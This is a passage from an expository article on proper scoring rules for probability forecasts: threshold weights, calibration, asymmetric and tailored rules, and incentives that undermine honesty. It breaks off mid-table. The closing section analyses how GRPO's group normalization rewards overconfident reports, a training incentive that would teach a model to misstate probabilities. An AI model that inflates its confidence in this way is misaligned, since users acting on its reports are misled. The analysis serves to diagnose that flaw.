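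A false alarm (an umbrella on a dry day) leaves Alice 2 worse off than she could have been, and a miss (no umbrella in the rain) leaves her 3 worse off. In general, if a false alarm costs F and a miss costs M, a user should act when (1 − q)F is less than qM, which means when q is above

c = F / (F + M).

Alice's threshold is 2/(2 + 3) = 0.4. A doctor who thinks a missed cancer is 49 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy has a threshold of 1/50, or 2%. Doubling both losses makes the decision matter twice as much but doesn't change the threshold, so we can set F + M to 1. The loss from a false alarm is then c, and the loss from a miss is 1 − c.

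Now suppose the true probability is q, but an AI reports p and the user believes it. If p and q are on the same side of c, the user takes the same action they would take if they knew q, so the error does no harm. If p and q are on opposite sides, the user takes the worse action and loses |q − c| on average, multiplied by the stakes. For example, when the true chance of rain is 30%, a report of 39% does Alice no harm, but she loses an average of 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 whether the report is 41% or 99%.

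### Every proper rule is an average over thresholds

We can turn any user's decision problem into a scoring rule by setting the penalty for a report equal to the loss from acting on it. Dawid and Musio prove in one line that such a rule is proper. A forecaster with belief q expects the lowest loss from the action that is best under q, and an honest report leads to that action. If the user's action depends only on whether the reported probability is above a threshold c, the rule is not strictly proper, because all reports on the same side of c lead to the same action. Accuracy is the rule of this kind with c = 50%.

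The reverse is less obvious. Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966), in *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures*, studied how to score students who give a probability for each possible answer to a test question. For questions with two possible answers, they found the condition a scoring rule must meet for only honesty to maximize a student's expected score, and a way to generate a practically unlimited number of rules that meet it, both symmetric and asymmetric. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, credit them with first writing proper rules as an integral, and Mark Schervish, who wrote *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989), with recognizing that the integral adds up decision problems with different costs.

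Setting aside some irregular cases and amounts that depend only on the outcome, every proper rule for a yes/no event, written as a penalty, has the form

∫ₚ¹ (1 − c) w(c) dc if the event happens,

∫₀ᵖ c w(c) dc if it does not,

where w is the weight function. If the event happens, the users who lose are those with thresholds above p, because the report told them not to act. Each of them bears the cost of a miss, 1 − c. If it does not happen, the users with thresholds below p acted needlessly, and each bears the cost of a false alarm, c.

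The convex curve G explains why this works for every rule. The best expected reward for a user with threshold c is −q(1 − c) when q is below c and −c(1 − q) when it is above. These are two straight lines that meet at c, where the slope rises by exactly 1. Adding together many such bent lines, with more weight on some thresholds than others, can produce any convex curve apart from a straight line, which changes the score only by an amount that depends on the outcome. The weight at each threshold is therefore the rate at which the slope of G rises there, or its second derivative:

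- Brier: G = −p(1 − p) has slope 2p − 1, so w(c) = 2.
- Log: G = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) has slope ln(p/(1 − p)), so w(c) = 1/(c(1 − c)).
- Spherical: G = √(p² + (1 − p)²) has slope (2p − 1)/√(p² + (1 − p)²), so w(c) = (c² + (1 − c)²)^(−3/2).

Putting w = 2 into the integrals gives (1 − p)² and p², which is the Brier score. A misreport leads only users with thresholds between p and q to take the wrong action, and each loses |q − c| in expectation. With the Brier weight, these losses add up to (p − q)².

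### What the three rules assume about users

The weight at a threshold combines how likely users are to have that threshold with how much they have at stake. Levinstein gives an example that fits the Brier score exactly. Someone will offer you a bet that pays $2 if an event happens, at a price chosen at random between $0 and $2, so all thresholds are equally likely and the stakes are always the same. The next table shows the total weight each rule gives to each of three ranges of thresholds.

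| Rule | 0.1% to 1% | 1% to 10% | 10% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 2.31 | 2.40 | 2.20 |
| Brier | 0.018 | 0.18 | 0.80 |
| Spherical | 0.009 | 0.11 | 0.88 |

The log score gives the three ranges roughly equal weight. As Flores and colleagues point out, it spreads its weight evenly over the logarithm of the odds. This suits users who disagree by orders of magnitude about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, with some saying 10 times and others 1,000 times. The Brier score gives the lowest range very little weight because few thresholds fall in it. The spherical score's weight peaks at 50%, where it is 2.8 times as high as at 0% or 100%, so this score suits users who mainly want to know whether an event is more likely than not.

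Few real users fit any of these exactly. A homeowner who puts the chance of a fire at 1% will pay far more for insurance than one who puts it at 0.01%, so Levinstein thinks the log score is roughly right for this question. But the difference between one in a million and one in ten million has almost no effect on what the homeowner does, and it still affects the log score. For rain, most decisions depend on whether the probability is above or below about 50%, and Levinstein prefers the spherical score.

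In *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026) call the assumptions behind all the usual scores "pathological". Accuracy treats a miss and a false alarm as always equally bad, and the Brier score gives all decision thresholds equal weight. The log score puts unlimited weight on thresholds near 0 and 1, where one kind of error is almost harmless and users hardly need a forecast.

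The criticism of the log score is only partly fair, because at low thresholds the loss from a false alarm shrinks as the weight grows. For any report above 0.1%, the users with thresholds below 0.1% add at most 0.001 in total to the log loss. They can add more only when the report is below 0.1% and the event happens, and then the report did mislead some of them. If the event happens after a report of zero, the report misled every user who should have acted, however low their threshold, and the weights of these users add up to infinity. Clipping reports at 0.001 and 0.999 removes the users with thresholds beyond those limits from the average. A developer who knows which thresholds matter can use a rule that counts only those, or reward a language model according to them.

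No choice of weights produces the expected calibration error (ECE). Decision losses add up question by question, while the effect of one report on the ECE depends on the other reports in its bin. Schneider and colleagues use this difference to prove that no mixture of threshold users would always rank forecasts as the ECE does.

The theory also leaves out users whose decisions depend on each other. A hospital with ten free intensive care beds gives them to the ten patients at highest risk, whatever the exact probabilities are. Schneider and colleagues prove that no mixture of users who choose a fixed number from a longer list always ranks forecasters the same way as the log score, Brier score or ECE.

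### Two forecasters who are both calibrated

Suppose a quarter of questions have a true probability of 1%, a quarter 5%, a quarter 45% and a quarter 55%. A rare-event specialist correctly reports 1% and 5% but says 50% for every close call. A close-call specialist correctly reports 45% and 55% but says 3% for every rare event. Both are perfectly calibrated, so with unlimited data each would have an ECE of zero. The table gives their average loss compared with reporting the true probabilities.

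| Judge | Rare-event specialist | Close-call specialist | Who does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log score | 0.0025 | 0.0037 | Rare-event specialist |
| Brier score | 0.00125 | 0.00020 | Close-call specialist |
| Spherical score | 0.00176 | 0.00011 | Close-call specialist |
| User with a 2% threshold | 0 | 0.0025 | Rare-event specialist |
| User with a 50% threshold | 0.0125 | 0 | Close-call specialist |

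The user with a 2% threshold who hears "3%" acts on every rare event, including those with a true probability of 1%, and loses 0.01 on each of these. The rare-event specialist doesn't help the user with a 50% threshold on close calls, so whichever action that user chooses is wrong for half of them and loses 0.05 each time.

Users with thresholds between 1% and 5% do better with the rare-event specialist, those with thresholds between 45% and 55% do better with the close-call specialist, and everyone else does equally well with either. The log score gives the first group a total weight of 1.65 and the second 0.40, while the Brier score gives them 0.08 and 0.20.

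Sometimes one forecaster scores better whatever the weights. Levinstein compares two well-calibrated forecasters of the same event, one who says 20% or 80% and one who says 40% or 60%. The first has the better expected score under every strictly proper rule, because no user does worse with those reports and some do better. But DeGroot (1987) explains in *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion* that this ordering is only partial. Many pairs of well-calibrated experts, like the two specialists, have no ranking that all users would accept.

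The choice of rule also affects what evidence a forecaster should look for. In another of Levinstein's examples, Alice gives her baseball team a 50% chance of winning. She can find out who is pitching, which will move the probability to 25% or 75%, or she can consult a source that has a 20% chance of revealing the winner and otherwise gives no information. The pitcher's name gives the better expected Brier score (0.1875 against 0.2), but the other source gives the better expected log loss (0.555 against 0.562). If we calculate the expected loss at each threshold, the pitcher's name is more useful to people with thresholds between about 31% and 69%, and the other source is more useful to everyone else.

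Flores and colleagues found a reversal of this kind in medical data. Doctors may offer tamoxifen to women at high risk of breast cancer, but recommendations for the minimum risk vary from 1.66% to 3%. The researchers adjusted one prediction model to a threshold of 2% during training. Its overall scores were much worse than those of an unadjusted version, with a Brier score of 0.0415 against 0.0263 and a log loss of 0.193 against 0.155. But over the thresholds that doctors use, its losses from decisions were nearly a fifth lower.

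Schneider and colleagues tested how well general-purpose scores predict profits for a wind farm operator, who must offer electricity a day ahead and may pay a penalty if production differs from the offer. They ranked forecasting models by each score and by the operator's earnings, then measured how well the rankings agreed, from −1 to 1. The median agreement was −0.16 for log loss and −0.24 for calibration error. Their own metrics, which average over more plausible decisions, reached only 0.16 and were also negative on some test sets. These results give more reason to distrust general-purpose scores than to adopt any particular replacement.

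### The gambler behind the log score

Some users, like the gambler in the betting argument for the log score, decide how much to stake as well as whether to act. John Kelly showed in 1956 that a gambler's wealth grows fastest in the long run if they stake in proportion to their true beliefs. If the true probability is q, staking according to p reduces the expected growth in the logarithm of their wealth by exactly as much as reporting p instead of q reduces their expected log score.

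Suppose a winning stake doubles and the true probability of yes is 60%. An honest gambler puts 60% of their money on yes and 40% on no, so each round multiplies their wealth by 1.2 or 0.8. An overconfident gambler splits it 80–20, so each round multiplies their wealth by 1.6 or 0.4. If yes wins 60 of 100 rounds, the honest gambler ends with about 7.5 times their starting money, and the overconfident one ends with about 1/4,700 of theirs.

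The overconfident gambler's expected wealth, however, grows by 12% a round, compared with 4% for the honest gambler, because a few extremely lucky runs outweigh all the near-bankruptcies. Someone who wanted the highest expected wealth would put everything on yes each time. Kelly's argument therefore supports the log score for users whose gains and losses compound, such as an investor who reinvests everything. It is much less relevant to a user who makes many separate decisions with small, fixed stakes.

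### Accuracy for use, or for its own sake

Levinstein's paper addresses a philosophical debate over accuracy-first epistemology, the view that accuracy is the only thing that makes beliefs good as beliefs, apart from any practical benefit. James Joyce used this idea in 1998 to argue that degrees of belief should follow the laws of probability, because if they break those laws, some other set that follows them is more accurate however the world turns out.

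The argument works only with strictly proper measures of accuracy. Levinstein objects that the idea of being close to the truth doesn't obviously rule out improper measures such as the absolute error, and that even among strictly proper measures, it is unclear which one a person should use.

Levinstein's solution starts from practical value. You don't know which decisions you will face, but you have some idea of how likely each threshold is and how much will be at stake. Averaging the expected loss from acting on a belief over these possible decisions gives a proper rule, and a strictly proper one if you can't rule out any range of thresholds. So the right measure of accuracy depends on the decisions you expect, and can differ from question to question. A belief about tomorrow's rain counts for more than one about whether the number of grains of sand in the Sahara is odd, because nobody is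 likely to act on the second.

People who value accuracy for itself can reply that this changes the subject. A belief about the Sahara can be accurate or inaccurate even if nobody ever uses it, and a change in someone's plans does not make their beliefs more accurate. Some of them say the choice of accuracy measure expresses a person's own intellectual values. Others, including Richard Pettigrew, think one measure is right for everyone, usually the Brier score. Levinstein accepts that they may yet find a purely intellectual justification for proper rules.

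Developers of an AI system that people consult before acting can apply the practical account by investigating what users do with the answers. Levinstein's derivation assumes that neither the forecast nor the user's action changes the chance of the event, but a forecast can change it. For example, if an AI warns that a bank will probably fail, the warning may cause withdrawals that make it fail.

### When the developer does not know the users

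The developer of a general-purpose AI can't list the decisions that its users will make. In *U-Calibration*, Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023) ask what a forecaster can guarantee to all users at once. They measure each user's regret, which is how much worse the user did than they would have done by relying on the base rate.

A good Brier score does not guarantee low regret. In one example, half of the events happen, and a forecaster always says 0 or 1 and is right 80% of the time. The forecaster's average Brier score is 0.20, better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. A user with a 10% threshold gains 0.9 by acting when the event happens and loses 0.1 by acting when it does not. Not acting loses 0.9 when the event happens and gains 0.1 when it does not. If this user relies on the base rate, they always act and earn 0.4 per event on average. They earn only 0.3 if they follow the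 forecaster, because the forecasts of 0 lead them not to act on a fifth of the events that happen.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, under any bounded proper rule, a forecaster can score as well as reporting the base rate every time would, while some user's regret grows in proportion to the number of events.

The log score is unbounded, so this forecaster would get an infinite loss after its first mistake. But if the forecaster says 5% and 95% instead of 0 and 1, and is still right 80% of the time, its average log loss is 0.64, better than the 0.69 from always saying 50%. It also beats the base rate on the Brier and spherical scores. The user with a 10% threshold still earns only 0.3, because 5% is below the threshold. If the forecaster gave the calibrated reports of 20% and 80%, this user would always act and earn 0.4.

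Calibration protects every user. On the days when a calibrated forecaster says 30%, the event happens 30% of the time, so acting on the report is the best single policy for those days and cannot do worse than following the base rate. Kleinberg and colleagues show that when calibration is imperfect, a user's total regret is at most four times the total calibration error, if the user's payoffs stay between −1 and 1. *Proper Calibeating* (2026), by Foster and Hart, shows that calibration under the Brier score carries over to all proper rules. "Calibeating" means improving on another forecaster's score by at least the amount that forecaster lost through miscalibration. A procedure that does this under the Brier score, however, may fail to do so under another proper rule.

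But calibration is a stricter requirement than users need. Suppose half of the events happen, and a forecaster who always says 50% starts moving each report a different tiny amount toward the actual outcome. No user is worse off, but every report is now unique and is compared only with its own outcome, so the calibration error jumps from zero to about 0.5 per event. Calibration is also hard to achieve when the events follow no stable pattern. Over T events, the best guarantee known in 2023 was that the total error would grow no faster than about T^(2/3), and no method could keep it below about T^0.528 in the worst case.

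Kleinberg and colleagues therefore measure regret directly. Their measure, U-calibration error, is the largest regret that any user with bounded payoffs would have. They also give a randomized forecasting method that keeps this error on the order of √T over T events, so each user's average regret per event shrinks toward zero about as fast as if the forecaster had known that user's goals in advance.

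For yes/no events, an evaluator can check this without considering every possible user. The largest regret among users with a single threshold is at least half the U-calibration error, so the evaluator only needs to compute the regret at each threshold and take the largest. For the forecaster who says 0 or 1, this calculation shows what an average score does not reveal, that users with thresholds between 20% and 80% gain from the forecasts while everyone outside that range would do better with the base rate.

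The guarantee is modest because a forecaster who always reports the base rate has an error of zero, as with the ECE. Both specialists in the earlier example also have zero error. An evaluator still needs a proper score to measure how much the forecasts add, and even then, different users may disagree about which forecaster adds more.

The single-threshold check doesn't work with more than two outcomes, and a forecaster who is well calibrated for each outcome separately can still mislead some users. *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2025) starts from a given user's payoffs and measures the gap between the payoff the forecasts lead the user to expect and the payoff the user receives. If the gap is small, the user knows what to expect, though better forecasts might still have earned them more.

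## Asymmetric rules for unequal costs and uneven base rates

A developer who knows how much each kind of error harms users, or how often the events happen, can build that knowledge into the scoring rule, which usually makes the rule asymmetric. Robert Winkler designed asymmetric rules in 1994 to compare forecasters' skill fairly across easy and hard questions. Others give extra weight to the decision thresholds that matter to a particular user.

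### Measuring skill against a base rate

Suppose it rains on 10% of days in one city and 50% in another, and a forecaster in each city reports the local base rate every day. Their expected Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.25. Neither forecaster knows anything about individual days, but the one in the dry city gets a much better score.

Winkler's paper, *Evaluating Probabilities*, traces the problem to symmetry. Under the usual rules, a perfectly calibrated forecaster has the worst expected score when the probability is one half, so questions near one half look like failures of skill. Winkler moved this low point to a baseline c, such as the base rate. In the quadratic version, where higher is better, the score is

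[(1 − c)² − (1 − p)²] / T if the event happens,

[c² − p²] / T if it does not,

where T is (1 − c)² for reports at or above the baseline and c² for reports below it.

The numerator of each fraction is the improvement on the baseline's Brier score. Dividing by T gives a forecaster who is certain and right a score of 1, whether or not the event happens. With a baseline of 10%, an honest forecaster expects 0 when the probability is 10%, 0.25 when it is 5% or 55%, and 1 when it is 0% or 100%. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) notes that the same construction works with other proper rules, including the log score.

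Meteorologists already had a simpler skill score, the percentage by which a forecaster's average Brier score improves on that of the base rate. *Evaluating probability forecasts* (Lai, Gross and Shen, 2011) points out that it is not proper. On a single question with a baseline of 10%, it divides the forecaster's squared error by 0.81 if it rains and by 0.01 if it doesn't. An error on a dry day counts 81 times as much as the same error on a rainy day, so a forecaster who believes there is a 50% chance of rain does best by reporting about 1.2%. Averaging over many days weakens the incentive to misreport, because one day's weather then barely changes the divisor. Winkler's divisor doesn't depend on the weather. It changes only when a report crosses the baseline, and nobody gains by crossing it dishonestly, because a report on the opposite side of the baseline from the forecaster's true belief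 has a negative expected score.

Winkler tested the rule on precipitation forecasts that the US National Weather Service made 12 to 24 hours ahead for 20 cities between 1966 and 1983. According to Lai and colleagues, the correlation with the base rate of precipitation was 0.87 for the Brier score, 0.76 for the simple skill score and 0.44 for Winkler's score. They also checked 2005 to 2009 forecasts for six cities, from Las Vegas to Portland, using baselines from the previous three years. The slope against the base rate was 0.95 for the simple skill score and 0.12 for Winkler's. These results are encouraging, but a low correlation doesn't prove that a score measures skill. Random numbers would also be uncorrelated with the base rate, and forecasters may in fact be better at predicting rain in wet places.

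Winkler's rule subtracts the baseline's score from the Brier score, then divides by T. Forbes (2012), in *Compatible Weighted Proper Scoring Rules*, shows that subtracting the baseline's score from any strictly proper rule moves the low point to the baseline without changing the forecaster's incentives. Dividing by T, however, changes which errors the rule penalizes most. With a baseline of 10%, the weight function is 200 below the baseline and about 2.5 above it, so the rule penalizes an error of one percentage point 81 times as heavily below the baseline as above it.

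This makes scores erratic for rare events. With a baseline of 5%, reporting a 0% chance of rain scores −39 if it rains, while the best possible score on any day is 1. Lai and colleagues found much wider margins of error for cities where it rained on fewer than 10% of days.

Winkler's score suits AI evaluations in which some systems are right far more often than others. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) trained small models, called assessors, to predict from a question's text whether a given language model would answer it correctly. An assessor that always reports a language model's average accuracy has a Brier score of 0.09 if the model is right 10% of the time and 0.19 if it is right 75% of the time. Its Winkler score is zero in both cases. Across 492 pairs of language models and assessors, most Winkler scores were close to zero and the best were only around 0.15,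 so the assessors did little better than reporting the average.

### Emphasizing the threshold where a user acts

Suppose a user acts when the reported probability reaches 25%, because a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm. This user needs a rule that puts the most weight on reports near 25%, however common the event is. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, call this tailoring the rule to the threshold. Their beta family, with weight function t^(α−1)(1−t)^(β−1), is a convenient way to do it.

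If α and β are both positive, the total weight is finite and we can scale it to 1. The penalty is then β/(α + β) for reporting 0 when the event happens, and α/(α + β) for reporting 1 when it doesn't. For our user these penalties should be 0.75 and 0.25, so α/(α + β) should equal the threshold, 0.25. The pairs (1, 3), (2, 6) and (30, 90) all satisfy this, but a larger sum α + β concentrates the weight more narrowly around 25%. A developer can choose a large sum if they are sure of the user's threshold and a small one if they are not.

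Under the (1, 3) rule, the penalty is ¾(1 − p)⁴ if the event happens and 3p²/2 − 2p³ + 3p⁴/4 if it does not. Merkle and Steyvers compare this rule with (30, 90) in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*. The table gives the penalties under both rules, scaled as above.

| Report | (1, 3), happened | (1, 3), did not happen | (30, 90), happened | (30, 90), did not happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.492 | 0.013 | 0.750 | 0.000 |
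| 0.20 | 0.307 | 0.045 | 0.670 | 0.018 |
| 0.30 | 0.180 | 0.087 | 0.072 | 0.216 |
| 0.50 | 0.047 | 0.172 | 0.000 | 0.250 |
| 0.85 | 0.000 | 0.247 | 0.000 | 0.250 |

The (30, 90) rule has about 80% of its weight between 20% and 30%, so its penalties change mostly in that range. It comes close to scoring only whether the report was above or below 25%. The (1, 3) rule has 17% of its weight in that range. Its weight is highest at zero and falls steadily, so 25% is its average threshold but not its most heavily weighted one.

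Both rules are strictly proper because they put some weight on every range of thresholds. But under (30, 90), the scores for reports of 0.5 and 0.85 differ by less than five billionths of a point, whether or not the event happens. Merkle and Steyvers call such a rule "practically non-strict".

A difference this small is effectively useless as a training signal. If the event doesn't happen, a program that stores scores in ordinary single-precision numbers rounds both penalties to exactly 0.25. The weight at 50% is about a ten-millionth of its peak, so a program that adjusts an internal probability step by step would hardly move a report of 50% toward a true probability of 85%. Reinforcement learning has the same problem, because it can't favor one sampled report over another when both get the same score. The (1, 3) rule still separates the two reports, by 0.047 if the event happens and 0.075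 if it doesn't. Researchers have trained language models to forecast with the intermediate pairs (2, 8) and (8, 8).

Merkle and Steyvers suggest first choosing α/(α + β) from the relative costs of the two errors, then trying a few values of α + β. In their experience, sums above about 100 all lead to similar conclusions. The ratio matters more and can change forecasters' ranks considerably.

### Rules built from a user's utility

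The two numbers α and β describe a user only roughly. In *Tailored Scoring Rules for Probabilities* (2011), Johnstone, Jose and Winkler start instead from the user's utility, which is how much the user values each possible result. The score for a report is the utility the user gets from acting on it, so the rule is proper for the same reason as rules built from decision losses.

Suppose an investor can buy a contract that costs 50 cents and pays $1 if an event happens, but can't bet against the event. Like Kelly's gambler, they want to maximize the expected logarithm of their wealth. If the AI reports a probability p above 50%, they stake a fraction 2p − 1 of their wealth. Their wealth is then multiplied by 2p if the event happens and by 2(1 − p) if it doesn't, so the report scores ln(2p) or ln(2(1 − p)). If the AI reports 50% or less, they don't buy, and the score is zero either way. The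 rule is asymmetric because the investor can't bet against the event. It equals the log score plus a constant above 50% and is flat below.

The score also depends on the investor's attitude to risk. Suppose they can bet both ways at even odds but value a wealth of w at −1/w, which makes them more cautious than Kelly's gambler. With a belief of 60%, they split their money about 55–45 instead of 60–40. The same method then produces the score −√((1 − p)/p), apart from constants. This rule did best in Neyman's comparison of incentives for gathering information, and it belongs to the beta family at (−½, −½). Buja and colleagues also found that it is implicit in boosting, a popular way of combining many weak classifiers into a strong one.

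A tailored rule works well only if it is based on an accurate description of the user. Merkle and Steyvers report that Johnstone, Jose and Winkler acknowledge the difficulty, or even impossibility, of stating the utility of every action in complex situations or when several people use the same forecast. A trading firm with one AI system and one account might manage it, but the developer of a public chatbot could not.

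### A dispute over thresholds in medicine

Doctors often know roughly where their thresholds lie. Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers argued in 2017 that the Brier score is a poor guide for them because it averages over thresholds no clinician would use. For a lymph node biopsy, for example, plausible thresholds might run from 5% to 20%. Only 15% of the Brier score's weight falls in that range, so a model's score depends mostly on thresholds doctors wouldn't use for that decision.

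They preferred net benefit, which is the share of patients who are true positives minus c/(1 − c) times the share who are false positives, where c is the threshold. At a threshold of 10%, nine unnecessary biopsies cancel out one cancer found. If a model finds 80 cancers among 1,000 patients and sends 180 healthy patients for biopsy, its net benefit is 0.08 − 0.18/9 = 0.06. Doctors can plot net benefit against the threshold, which is called decision curve analysis.

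Flores and colleagues accept the objection but not the conclusion that doctors should give up proper scores. They show that net benefit at a threshold c equals the base rate minus L/(1 − c), where L is the average decision loss at that threshold. Net benefit and decision loss therefore rank models the same way at any one threshold. The Brier score averages these losses across thresholds, and the two sides disagree about which thresholds to include.

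Their solution is to average only over a chosen interval. For an interval of 5% to 20%, an evaluator clips every report to that range, then calculates the Brier score as usual. Subtracting the score that perfect forecasts would get after the same clipping makes a perfect model's loss zero. The log score also has a bounded version that clips reports in the same way. In both cases, the evaluator sets the limits according to the users' decisions, whereas the usual clipping limits of 0.001 and 0.999 serve mainly to avoid infinite penalties.

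When Flores and colleagues repeated the comparisons from the 2017 paper, the bounded Brier score ranked models similarly to net benefit at a 5% threshold. The rankings differed only where net benefit varied a lot between thresholds.

One could also average net benefit over the interval. Flores and colleagues object that this treats the value of a correct treatment as the same for everyone, even though patients who agree about the value of survival may disagree about how bad the side effects are. The objection matters in principle, but the two averages would usually be close between 5% and 20%, because the divisor 1 − c only falls from 0.95 to 0.80.

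Like any clipped score, a bounded score is proper but not strictly proper. With these limits, reports of 21% and 95% get the same score, as do reports of 0.1% and 4%. If the true probability is 60%, reporting 21% adds nothing to the expected loss, while under the ordinary Brier score it adds 0.15. A doctor deciding only whether to order a biopsy doesn't need to know whether the probability is 21% or 60%, but the patient might, and so might the colleague who decides how urgently to see them.

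Flores and colleagues prefer an interval to a beta rule because doctors can say which thresholds would be too low or too high, but can't easily justify a number for how spread out the thresholds are. Merkle and Steyvers concede that α + β has no simple interpretation. But an interval that ends at 20% gives a threshold of 19% full weight and one of 21% none, which is a much sharper distinction than most doctors would draw.

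### Should developers tailor the training rule?

The best argument for tailoring the scoring rule is that every real model makes errors, and a tailored rule can push them away from the thresholds that matter. Buja and colleagues expect this to help most with simple models, such as linear ones, which can't fit the true probabilities closely, and to help less with more flexible models. Large language models are very flexible, so by this reasoning tailoring should help them less, although limited data will still leave them with errors to move.

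The tamoxifen model that Flores and colleagues adjusted to a 2% threshold was the best of the four they compared at the thresholds doctors use. It stayed the best when they changed that range modestly, but became the worst as the range widened toward all thresholds. A hospital that used the model only to decide about tamoxifen would benefit, but one that used its reports for a decision with a much higher threshold could do worse than with an ordinary model.

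Costs also change. Suppose a developer trains a model with the (30, 90) rule for a treatment that doctors give when the risk is at least 25%. Later studies find that the treatment has serious side effects, and the threshold rises to 60%. The model may still report 50% for patients whose true risk is 85%, because the rule barely penalized that error in training. Doctors who rely on the report will leave those patients untreated, at an average loss of 0.25 per patient on the scale where the costs of a miss and a false alarm add up to 1. The developer would have to retrain the model to correct this.

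A general-purpose AI faces this problem from the start because its users have different thresholds at the same time. An honest and accurate probability is useful to all of them, so there is little need to build any one threshold into the training.

Changing the rule takes almost no effort when judging a model, unlike when training one. An evaluator who has kept the reports and outcomes can recalculate the scores for any interval in seconds, and can score the same model separately for biopsies and surgery. Flores and colleagues present their bounded scores as a way to evaluate models for use, rather than as training losses.

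A developer who still wants to tailor the training can mix two rules. A reward of nine parts bounded Brier score and one part ordinary Brier score is strictly proper, because the ordinary part gives some weight to every threshold. Reporting 21% when the true probability is 60% would then lower the expected reward by 0.015, whereas under the bounded score alone it would not lower it at all. That penalty is a tenth of the ordinary Brier penalty, but millions of times larger than the score differences between reports of 50% and 85% under the (30, 90) rule.

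## When a proper rule stops rewarding honesty

A proper scoring rule makes honest reporting the best strategy for a forecaster who only wants to maximize their expected score. But someone who is paid according to their score may care more about avoiding a bad payment or beating a rival, and a training algorithm may alter the scores before a model learns from them. In these cases the rule is still proper, but the best report may no longer be the honest one.

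### Forecasters who dislike risk

Suppose a forecaster earns $100 × (1 − Brier score) and believes an event has an 80% chance. An honest report pays $96 if the event happens and $36 if it does not. A report of 74% pays about $93 or $45, which lowers the average payment by only 36 cents but raises the lower payment by about $9. If the forecaster values money by its square root, so that each extra dollar matters less than the one before, their best report is about 74%. If they believed the chance was 20%, their best report would be about 26%.

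Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues (2009), in *A Truth Serum for Non-Bayesians*, correct for this hedging by measuring it. They first ask each participant about events with known probabilities, such as rolls of dice, and fit a curve that links the known probability to the report. They then use the curve to convert the participant's reports about other events back into probabilities. If someone reports 74% for a known chance of 80%, they treat that person's later reports of 74% as 80%. The correction doesn't remove the effect of any extra caution people feel when nobody knows the true probability.

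Another solution is the binarized scoring rule, under which the forecaster wins a fixed prize with probability 1 minus their Brier score. Because the forecaster either wins the prize or doesn't, even a risk-averse one should want the highest chance of winning.

In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) asked participants to report a probability they already knew, so any other answer was false. When participants had full information about the incentives, more than 40% of reports were false, and only 15% of participants told the truth every time. The false reports tended toward the middle of the scale. Participants were more truthful when the researchers withheld the numbers behind the incentives. In a separate test, participants chose directly among the gambles that the rule offers, without reporting any belief, and most did not pick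 the one with the best chance of winning.

One possible reason is the rule's payoffs. If the known probability is 80%, reporting 70% lowers the chance of winning from 96% to 91% if the event happens, but raises it from 36% to 51% if it doesn't. Gaining 15 points for a loss of 5 looks like a good trade to anyone who forgets that the loss is four times as likely. Reporting 70% lowers the overall chance of winning by only one percentage point, so the rule does little to discourage the mistake.

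Policy gradient training maximizes the average reward, so it does not itself add risk aversion. But a developer can accidentally add it by applying a nonlinear function to the score to compress large penalties. A proper score stays proper when multiplied by a positive constant, whereas training on the square root of 1 minus the Brier score would teach a model to report 74% when it should report 80%.

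### Prizes for the best score

In many forecasting contests, only the forecaster with the best score wins a prize. Suppose two people forecast one event, and one of them believes it has a 70% chance. Under the log, Brier or spherical score, whoever reported the higher probability wins if the event happens, and the other wins if it doesn't. The forecaster who believes 70% therefore expects a 70% chance of winning with the higher report and a 30% chance with the lower one. If the rival is equally likely to report anything from 0 to 100%, regardless of the outcome, an honest report of 70% wins 58% of the time and a report of 100% wins 70% of the time. The log score gives an infinite penalty to a report of 100% if the event doesn't happen, but this doesn't deter the forecaster because the size of a loss doesn't affect the prize.

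A longer contest still rewards reports that differ from everyone else's. Suppose 100 people forecast 20 independent events, each with a true probability of 70%. If all of them report 70%, they tie and each has a 1% chance of the prize. Someone who instead reports 80% every time has a worse expected Brier score but a 24% chance of winning, because they beat all the others if at least 16 events happen. Reporting 60% every time would give them a 23% chance.

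*Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) finds that forecasters who care about both their score and how they compare with a rival should typically exaggerate their probabilities toward 0 or 1. Well-calibrated forecasters then appear overconfident, and so does anyone who takes their reports at face value. A user who knows how strongly the forecasters compete can still infer their beliefs from their reports.

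Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2023) repair the contest itself in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*. They award the prize by a lottery in which each forecaster's chance of winning rises in a straight line with their own score. With two forecasters and one event, the chance is

½ + ½ × (own score − rival's score),

where each score is 1 minus the Brier score. Maximizing the chance of winning is now the same as maximizing the expected score. If the true probability is 70% and the rival says 40%, an honest report wins 54.5% of the time, while a report of 100% wins only 50% of the time.

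The disadvantage is that luck decides most of the result. To reduce the role of luck, Witkowski and colleagues hold a separate lottery for each event and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the better forecaster has a 54.5% chance of winning each lottery, they need about 330 events for a 95% chance of winning the prize. This version guarantees honesty only if learning the outcome of one event would not change a forecaster's beliefs about the others.

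### How standard GRPO teaches overconfidence

Standard GRPO creates a similar contest among a model's own attempts at a question, because it subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two attempts, this keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards. The better attempt gets the same signal whether its reward is higher by 0.01 or by 5.

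Larger groups have the same problem. Suppose an event has a true probability of 70%, and the model reports 70% in half of its attempts and 90% in the other half. The table shows the training signal for the 90% reports. A positive number makes the model more likely to report 90% in future.

| Reward | Event happens | Event does not happen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log, not divided | +0.126 | −0.549 | −0.077 |
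| Log, divided | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |
| Brier, not divided | +0.04 | −0.16 | −0.02 |
| Brier, divided | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |

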